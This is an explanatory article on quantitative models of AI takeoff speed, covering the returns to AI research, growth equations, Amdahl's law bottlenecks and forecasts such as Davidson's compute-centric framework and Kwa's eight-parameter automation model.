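# Quantitative models of AI takeoff speed and their use in judging policy

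## What takeoff speed means and what a model of it must specify

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match people at intellectual work to systems that far surpass them. Takeoff speed is how fast that transition happens or, more generally, how fast AI moves between two stated levels of capability. Takeoff speed has become a practical concern because AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building AI. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, progress could accelerate, leaving governments and safety researchers less time to react to each new level of capability. Since 2023, several groups have built numerical models of this process, mostly by borrowing from the economics of innovation.

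A takeoff forecast differs from a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach some level. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and superhuman AI in 2048 has a short timeline and a slow takeoff. Someone who expects human-level AI in January 2045 and superhuman AI a month later has a long timeline and a very fast takeoff. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI have come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) quite soon. Unlike people who worry more, they expect the world to change very slowly afterwards.

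Takeoff speed also differs from diffusion, the rate at which new capabilities change the economy. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately because one can be fast while the other is slow. Capability could climb steeply inside a few laboratories while the economy outside barely changes, and outsiders would then see little of the progress. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes the opposite case, in which AI improves gradually but adds little to output until it is nearly good enough to transform everything, so economic statistics jump late and suddenly.

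### The basic terms

Recursive self-improvement is feedback from AI capability to further AI improvement. Two researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR found that some writers apply the term to any such feedback, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for AI that improves itself without people. By Anthropic's own figures, its use of AI meets the loosest definition but not the strictest. AI wrote over 80% of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* But in August 2026, AI completed only 26% of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision. Because the term's meaning varies so much, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *The Economics of Recursive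 Self-Improvement*. They ask instead whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less, such as three years of advances in three months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time. That can happen in an equation but not in a physical system, so the looser sense is more useful for policy.

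A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress driven only by better algorithms, data and code, with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call it the classic scenario in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. It gets the most attention because its feedback loop can run quickly. A company that discovers a more efficient way to train models can use it at once on the chips it already owns, whereas a better chip design has to wait for manufacturing and factory construction, which Chan and colleagues estimate take years.

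Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance developers get from a given amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, efficiency doubled about every nine months. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by this efficiency, so a company that triples its chips and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute.

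Both quantities measure inputs to AI. A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, so an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Chan and colleagues write that by September 2026 the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from comparable tasks that take seconds in 2023.

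### From Good's argument to numbers

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good's premises imply that each machine improves on the last, but not by how much or how quickly. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement.

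Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made that gap the central problem. He called the missing quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking power an AI gets by spending its thinking power on improving itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. The Chicago pile ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because some neutrons are released late. If the promptly released neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth thus depends separately on the return per round and the duration of a round. Yudkowsky sketched three futures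 for AI, a "fizzle" for k below 1, a "combustion" for k slightly above it and an "explosion" for k far above it, and defended the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) revives the idea as a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the research productivity that an improvement adds with the growing difficulty of the next one.

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Paul Christiano instead expected a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Christiano's main reason was that a somewhat worse version of any technology usually comes first. A slightly less capable AI would come before an incredibly capable one, and would already have most of the impact.

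When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would precede powerful AI but denied that they would have a large impact. He gave two examples. The Chicago pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it was of little use for power. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. The essay had already responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, whereas engineers will optimise AI for usefulness at every step. Yudkowsky replied that this argument assumed a particular curve from inputs to outputs without specifying it.

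The complaint was fair, and it applied widely. Historical examples could not settle the matter, because some technologies arrive smoothly and others do not, and nobody had agreed on which features of AI determine whether it will. In 2013 Yudkowsky had proposed that each side turn its position into explicit growth curves and state which historical observations would rule them out, so that its predictions followed from calculation instead of judgement. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points to a little-known literature in which a few computer scientists applied differential equations to the problem, beginning with Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Current modelling owes more to economists' work on automation and growth, and to a long report by Tom Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the funder Open Philanthropy.

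### What a modeller has to choose

Estimating takeoff speed requires defining when takeoff starts and ends. Davidson's main interval starts with AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could automate all of them. He calls the starting point "fairly arbitrary", but a 5% threshold might reflect a single success such as driverless cars, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He also gives estimates for other intervals.

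| Clock starts | Clock stops | Davidson's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the general economy | AI could automate 100% of them | 2.9 years (median) |
| AI could automate 20% of tasks in software and hardware research | AI could automate 100% of them | 4.3 years (median) |
| AGI | Superintelligence, far beyond people at practically all cognitive tasks | Under 1 year (best guess) |

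All the rows describe the same imagined future. Its takeoff lasts only months if measured from AGI, but nearly four years if measured from 20% automation. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* recounts that people had called this kind of forecast "slow takeoff", a label Davidson considers a misnomer. "Fast" and "slow" have no fixed scale either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, reserved "fast" for minutes to days, so even Davidson's shortest interval would count as moderate. Forecasts from different groups can also measure different intervals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.5 years by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Because it covers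 a different interval, this estimate neither confirms nor contradicts Davidson's three years.

A model must also specify which quantity grows. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so many modellers track algorithmic efficiency, which they can measure. Ord points out that higher efficiency lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips without making any copy cleverer, and he suggests "labour explosion" as a more exact name for this growth. He regards models that track efficiency as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its intelligence.

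A modeller then needs an equation that relates research to progress. Ideas usually get harder to find, and the equation specifies how much harder. Whether fully automated research speeds up or fades depends on this. The modeller must also specify which inputs stay fixed. Holding the stock of chips constant isolates the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Davidson's model also lets chip quality and spending on chips rise, which gives AI more ways to improve and makes the forecast depend on assumptions about investment.

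AI capability can speed up progress only when AI is doing actual work. Davidson counts a task as automated only if AI can do it and there is enough computing power to run all the copies required. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Automated work can change a forecast substantially. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing his main interval takes about 12 years with human investment alone, and AI labour cuts that to about 5.

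Bottlenecks, by contrast, slow takeoff. If AI does nine-tenths of a research project instantly but people must still do the remaining tenth at their old pace, the project runs ten times faster. Making the AI better at its part cannot speed the project up further. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could impose similar limits, so a modeller must state how far a plentiful input can substitute for a scarce one.

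A model also needs an assumption about delays, because some steps take time however capable the researchers are. A large training run can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Davidson's model leaves out the lag between developing an AI and putting it to use, which biases it towards a faster takeoff. In Ord's analysis, how explosive growth can become depends heavily on the length of each round, which he calls the generation time.

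A model must also specify a ceiling on growth, or at least the point at which the model stops applying. Some growth equations reach infinity on a definite date, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects that to happen. Growth that follows such an equation for a while will level off somewhere. If the modeller does not say where, the most dramatic part of the forecast may come from a range in which the equation no longer applies.

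Since nobody knows most of these numbers well, modellers often use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain number a range of possible values, with a probability for each value. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the model, records the takeoff time, and repeats this many times. The spread of recorded times is the forecast. In Davidson's simulation, the main interval was shorter than 0.8 years in 10% of runs and longer than 12.5 years in another 10%, with a median of 2.9 years.

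That median is well below the 5 years his model gives when every input takes its best-guess value. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times the effective compute of 20% automation. In the simulation, however, draws in which AGI is easy to train cannot have so wide a gap. This lowers the median gap to about 2,000-fold and the takeoff to roughly 4 years. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work removes about another year. The way a modeller links the input ranges can therefore affect the result as much as where each range is centred.

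A simulation of this kind covers only the uncertainties built into it. Davidson's model could not represent sudden jumps in capability or lags in training and deployment, so he used his own judgment to adjust the results for them. His median stayed at about 3 years, but the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles widened to 0.3–20 years.

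## When AI research sustains its own acceleration

Once AI does all the work of improving AI software, each improvement lets the same chips carry out more research. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more work.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress therefore slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

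Now suppose each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The first still takes two months, but the second takes 1.5 months and the third a little over 1.1. The times keep shrinking, and the model reaches infinity at eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles every time.

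### The growth equation

Most takeoff models describe this contest with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, originally to explain how research raises productivity across a whole economy. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, which modellers usually measure by algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how productive they are. This version leaves out computing power and data for simplicity. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

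(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add to the rate of progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes", so theory usually caps λ at 1. At a λ of 0.7, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 62%.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a constant workforce produces exponential growth. In Eth and Davidson's toy examples, researchers never duplicate work, so λ is 1. β is about 1.58 in the example where progress slows down and 0.58 in the one where it speeds up.

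When people do the research, E depends on hiring. If E grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually does too. Its growth rate stays constant when the fall in A^(−β) exactly offsets the rise in E^λ, which happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. Software quality therefore grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce, and this ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

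Under steady growth, r is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the effort has to be cumulative because today's technology builds on all the work so far. Doubling the staff overnight does not double that total. By this measure, 200 people working for a year supply twice as much effort as 100 people in the same time.

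### The threshold under full automation

After full automation, E depends on A, because better software supplies more research labour. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. In one, all progress makes AI cheaper to run. Halving the cost of running an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. In the other, all progress makes AI cheaper to train, and the company uses the savings to train a more capable model. Here they assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Either way E = kA, where k is a constant, and substituting this into the equation gives:

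growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, and if the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. Since r = λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above 1. While people still do part of the research, E generally rises less than in proportion to A, so a higher r is needed.

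The assumption that E grows in proportion to A matters as much as the exponents do. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allow E to grow as some power of A, in which case that power times r must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Suppose developers halve a model's size without losing performance. The model then costs half as much to run. Under the usual rules for sizing models, it also needs half the training data, so it costs a quarter as much to train. If all progress were of this kind and A measured training efficiency, the number of copies would grow only as the square root of A, and r would have to exceed 2.

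The little evidence available is more favourable than that. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run image-recognition models halved about every 15 months, and the compute needed to train them about every 16. More capable researchers might also contribute more than a headcount would show. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

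No process can keep r above 1 forever. Davidson and colleagues cite human population growth as a feedback loop that accelerated for a long time, since more people produced both more food and more ideas for growing it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to go from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Such a loop slows once it approaches a physical limit. For AI software, Eth and Davidson expect that limit to be well above human level. They estimate that a human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, about a hundredth of the number used to train the largest models in early 2025. If a brain can learn with so few operations, AI training should have a lot of room to improve.

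### How quickly progress speeds up or fades

In a worked example in the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. For growth to become ten times faster, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine.

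They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. Nine doublings then take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By the time growth is ten times faster than today, software quality has risen about 500-fold, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to only about 19 months. The equation therefore implies infinitely many doublings within the next two months, so it must stop applying by then. Ord objects more generally to treating rounds of research as a continuous flow.

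With λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, progress slows instead. Because λ − β is −0.3, each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, software quality doubles only three times in the first 17 months, an eightfold improvement. By then, growth has slowed to about half its original pace.

The value of r determines only whether progress accelerates. The rate of acceleration depends on λ − β, which equals λ × (1 − 1/r). Two research fields with the same r can therefore accelerate at quite different rates, as the following cases show. All of them start with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

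| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until growth is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.82 | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 32 months |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.23 | Never |
| 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 1.35 | Never |

Halving both exponents in Chan and colleagues' example leaves r unchanged but nearly doubles the wait. Duplicated effort also makes a slowdown more gradual. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), but only 23% longer if λ is 0.7. A lower λ brings every path closer to steady exponential growth.

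The starting pace matters just as much, because every time in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took nine months, the average pace that Cunningham and colleagues report for matching GPT-2, growth would take almost three years to become ten times faster. If it took one month, growth would take under four months to speed up that much. Eth and Davidson use one month in their illustrations because they assume automation would suddenly add a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues' example starts at today's pace, so it includes no such jump.

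An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, but software can still improve very quickly for a year if the first doubling is fast enough. In one of Eth and Davidson's illustrations, r is 0.7, nobody duplicates work and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They roughly estimate that AI was already improving by a similar amount each year from software and hardware combined. If the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at that existing pace, and the second year about one and a half years' worth.

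### Estimating r from human research

Researchers estimate r mainly from the record of human research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the simplest method, dividing the growth rate of the results by that of the research effort. If efficiency grows by 30% a year while the number of researchers grows by 20%, r is about 1.5.

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated research effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. This effort grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity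 grew by 1.41%. Dividing productivity growth by the growth in effort gives an r of 0.27. Their own central estimate was 0.32, which means doubling cumulative research effort raises productivity by only about 25%.

Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the same data and found a similar r of about 0.25, but they could not estimate λ and β separately with much precision. Their best fit had a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. Effort and productivity both grew fairly steadily, so any pair of exponents with the right ratio fits the data about equally well. They calculated that 67 years of data gave only about as much information on the individual exponents as three independent observations would. They also could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

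Researchers can use steady historical growth to estimate r, and so whether progress would accelerate. But the speed of acceleration depends on λ − β, which such data barely constrain. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months is therefore less certain than the value of r it relies on.

An r of 0.3 for the whole economy would be bad news for a software intelligence explosion if it applied to AI. Returns differ greatly between technologies, however. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates for several areas of computing:

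| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Computing hardware | 5 to 7 |

The hardware figures come from Davidson's earlier work and are probably too high, because some of the gains attributed to research came from manufacturing experience and economies of scale. Even so, they show that ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Chip research has needed more and more people, but chips have improved faster than the research effort has grown.

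Image recognition is the closest of these areas to today's AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency there doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and it measured research effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. Its 90% range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for kinds of progress missing from the data, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips would be fixed. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if AI companies automated research and nobody intervened. Davidson and colleagues cite an r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that software progress would accelerate at about 50%. The two forecasts share an author and much of their evidence, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

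Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models. They compared growth in the number of papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing with estimates of how quickly training efficiency had improved. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models ran from about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, included values above and below it.

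Ho and Whitfill based a second estimate on OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold, its staff about 2.3-fold, and training efficiency across the field about threefold. They judged from OpenAI's budget that computation made up about two-thirds of research input and labour one-third. If those shares are also the weights of the two inputs, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

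### What could make the estimates wrong

Using counts of authors or papers to measure research effort could make the estimate of r too high or too low. A narrow count misses useful work in neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on computer vision research. A broad count includes many people whose work has nothing to do with language models. The error depends more on growth rates than on totals. A new field starts small and grows quickly, so a narrow count tends to exaggerate the growth in effort and make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill suspect their OpenAI estimate has this problem, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

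Because computing power grew over the same years, the estimated r looks too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, and some of their discoveries depended on it. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. Eth and Davidson add that each increase in scale may have made new easy improvements available, which would stop happening once the stock of chips stopped growing.

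Ho and Whitfill show how large this correction could be. In their example, labour and computation can each partly make up for a shortage of the other, and computation has two-thirds of the weight. If only labour can grow, r falls to a third of its estimated value. This lowers their central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, too low for acceleration. The true correction could be smaller or larger, because two versions of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) produced conflicting results on how well labour can replace computation.

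Most estimates of r measure only the efficiency of the main training run, which makes r look too low. They leave out post-training improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that these improvements were worth a threefold yearly increase in training computation, about as much as the gains in training algorithms. Including them could therefore double r. Eth and Davidson allow up to another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency figures do not capture. Both adjustments are rough judgements, but together they could raise r up to fourfold, more than offsetting the threefold cut for fixed computing power.

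The estimates also depend on how fast software has improved. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume that it was constant. Their OpenAI calculation uses threefold yearly growth, which is a doubling every 7.5 months, whereas Chan and colleagues begin their example with a doubling every 4.5 months. If the faster figure is right for the same period, the OpenAI estimate of r rises from 0.96, just below the threshold, to about 1.6, well above it.

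The fitted λ of 1.40 is another warning sign. It implies that doubling the number of researchers at a given moment multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call a value above 1 unrealistic, and Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. Ho and Whitfill attribute the high value to sparse data and hope that the ratio r = λ/β is still about right. If it is, capping λ at 1 also lowers β and leaves r at 1.39. Growth then becomes ten times faster after 23 months instead of 17. But if β is 1.01, the same cap lowers r to 0.99, and progress does not accelerate.

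## How better AI turns into automated research

The threshold of r = 1 applies once AI does all the research. Until then, a model must also specify how AI capability affects the automation share, which is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, and how the automation share affects the speed of research. In notes on the models of Cunningham and colleagues, METR (2026) calls the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship.

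### Amdahl's law

Most modellers start the second link from Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described how much faster a computation runs when several processors share it. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a project and does that part s times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole project speeds up by a factor of:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does its part in almost no time, the speed-up becomes 1/(1 − f). That is 2 when f is 50%, 10 when f is 90% and 100 when f is 99%.

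Making a small part of a project much faster speeds up the whole project only slightly. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), AI does 20% of a project 20 times faster, and the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. Late automation also increases speed far more than early automation. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, but going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten, because the part left to people shrinks tenfold.

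Anthropic has already met the limit that Amdahl's law describes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as its AI model, Claude, wrote more of the code. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work in general and treats the novel share of a task as the part that AI cannot speed up.

### How easily one task replaces another

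When some tasks become much faster, researchers can do more of them and less of others. If code takes almost no time to write, for example, they can try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build. Amdahl's law leaves out this adjustment because it assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions.

Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a team that spends its budget well will raise the ratio of the first to the second by σ%. When σ is 0, the proportions never change, and Amdahl's law holds exactly. When σ is between 0 and 1, plentiful work partly makes up for scarce work, but the scarce work still limits total output. When σ is 1 or more, the scarce work no longer sets that limit.

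For values of σ below 1, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the highest speed-up that unlimited AI labour could bring:

highest speed-up = (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Automation share | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

The result of this calculation is more sensitive to σ than to almost any other input, but nobody has measured σ for AI research tasks. Modellers usually choose a value between 0.5 and 0.67, taken from studies of how machines replace workers across whole economies.

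Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, finds some indirect evidence about σ in a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. At a σ of 0, extra code is useless without extra work of other kinds. Even instant coding would only free the coding half of the day for that other work, so both kinds of output could at most double, and an eightfold rise would be impossible. At a σ of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to make an hour of coding 114 times as productive, with researchers spending 3.5% of their time on code. At 0.5, an hour of coding would have to be 23 times as productive, with 17% of their time spent on code. Kwa considers anything more extreme than that implausible, so he puts σ at 0.5 or higher.

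Kwa's argument depends on the new code being as useful as the old. If three-quarters of it were padding or served no real purpose, useful output would only have doubled, which is consistent with a σ of 0. He lists wordy and barely useful code among his main doubts. The bound would also weaken if AI sped up the rest of the job.

Economists have long applied the same reasoning to growth in general. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) recounts a 2017 study of automation in production and research by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who found that sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded even if AI can replace people in generating ideas. But that conclusion assumes some work stays hard to automate. The speed at which the human share shrinks matters as much as its size, since in a later model that Chan and colleagues cite, automating both software and hardware research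 can set off an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa had modelled that speed in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He wanted a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters. His has eight. It links the automation share to effective compute, E, by a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1:

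f / (1 − f) = (E / E½)^v

E½ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v describes how strongly further gains in effective compute increase automation. Well past the halfway point, each doubling of effective compute automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks.

Kwa sets 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which means that going from 50% automation to 99% takes between about 1,000 and about 240 million times more effective compute. Under Amdahl's law, f/(1 − f) also equals the speed-up minus one. A three-parameter model from the AI Futures Project assumes that the coding speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so it describes the same curve whenever effective compute grows at a steady rate.

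Kwa then puts the automation share, f, into the growth equation. Human labour, L, goes only to tasks that AI cannot do, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f). Research input is (L/(1 − f))^a × C^c, where C is computing power and the exponents a and c set the weights of labour and computing power. He calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses".

| Input | Range or assumed path |
|---|---|
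| Automation share in January 2026 | 25% to 50%, a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's part of the combined exponent, a/(a + c) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined exponent, a + c | 0.8 to 1 |
| Rate at which ideas get harder to find, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Software improvement in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
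| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times higher. The date depends far more on β and 1/v than on the other inputs, but a β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034, and the median reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. The weight given to labour makes little difference, because automation and chip purchases are both raising research input quickly.

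The model's fast progress depends on those purchases. With staff and chips held constant, software progress could sustain its own acceleration only if a × v were larger than β. Kwa's highest values for a and v give 0.35 × 0.67, or about 0.23, and his lowest β is 0.3, so no combination of his inputs produces a software intelligence explosion. The model forecasts a date for near-complete automation under continued investment, and Kwa presents it as a timeline model, not a takeoff model. It leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing what to work on, which could make takeoff faster.

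Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions: AI never automates the last of the work, tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), and time horizons grow no faster than exponentially. His later estimate that σ is at least 0.5 suggests that the second is too strict. He also assumes that labour and computing power combine so that unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed workforce, which brings the date forward. The model further assumes that AI labour is never scarce, so an automated task never holds up the rest. Kwa doubts that anyone can check the model against the past, because there was so little automation before 2025.

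### Tadepalli's two conditions

The number of chips a company has limits how much AI labour it can use. Tadepalli models this limit with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing power for running AI researchers. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. The standard growth equation merges these two kinds of progress.

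Treating the quality and quantity of research labor as interchangeable implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, extra copies of an AI cannot do a task that is beyond its capability. Quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a task the AI can do, so doing an automated task better counts as doing it more efficiently.

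The next table shows the speed-up over human researchers working alone, calculated using Tadepalli's formula for total research output with a σ of 0.61. AI labour is in researcher-equivalents.

| AI labour relative to human labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, adding more AI labour soon helps little. Increasing it from ten times the human workforce to an unlimited amount raises the speed-up only from 4.3 to 5.9. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the work that does not improve comes to dominate the total cost. If AI labour stays at ten times the human workforce, going from 90% automation to 99% adds nothing to the speed-up, because the same AI labour spreads over more tasks and output cannot exceed what all the people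 and AI can produce together. Efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce, much as population growth enlarges a human one.

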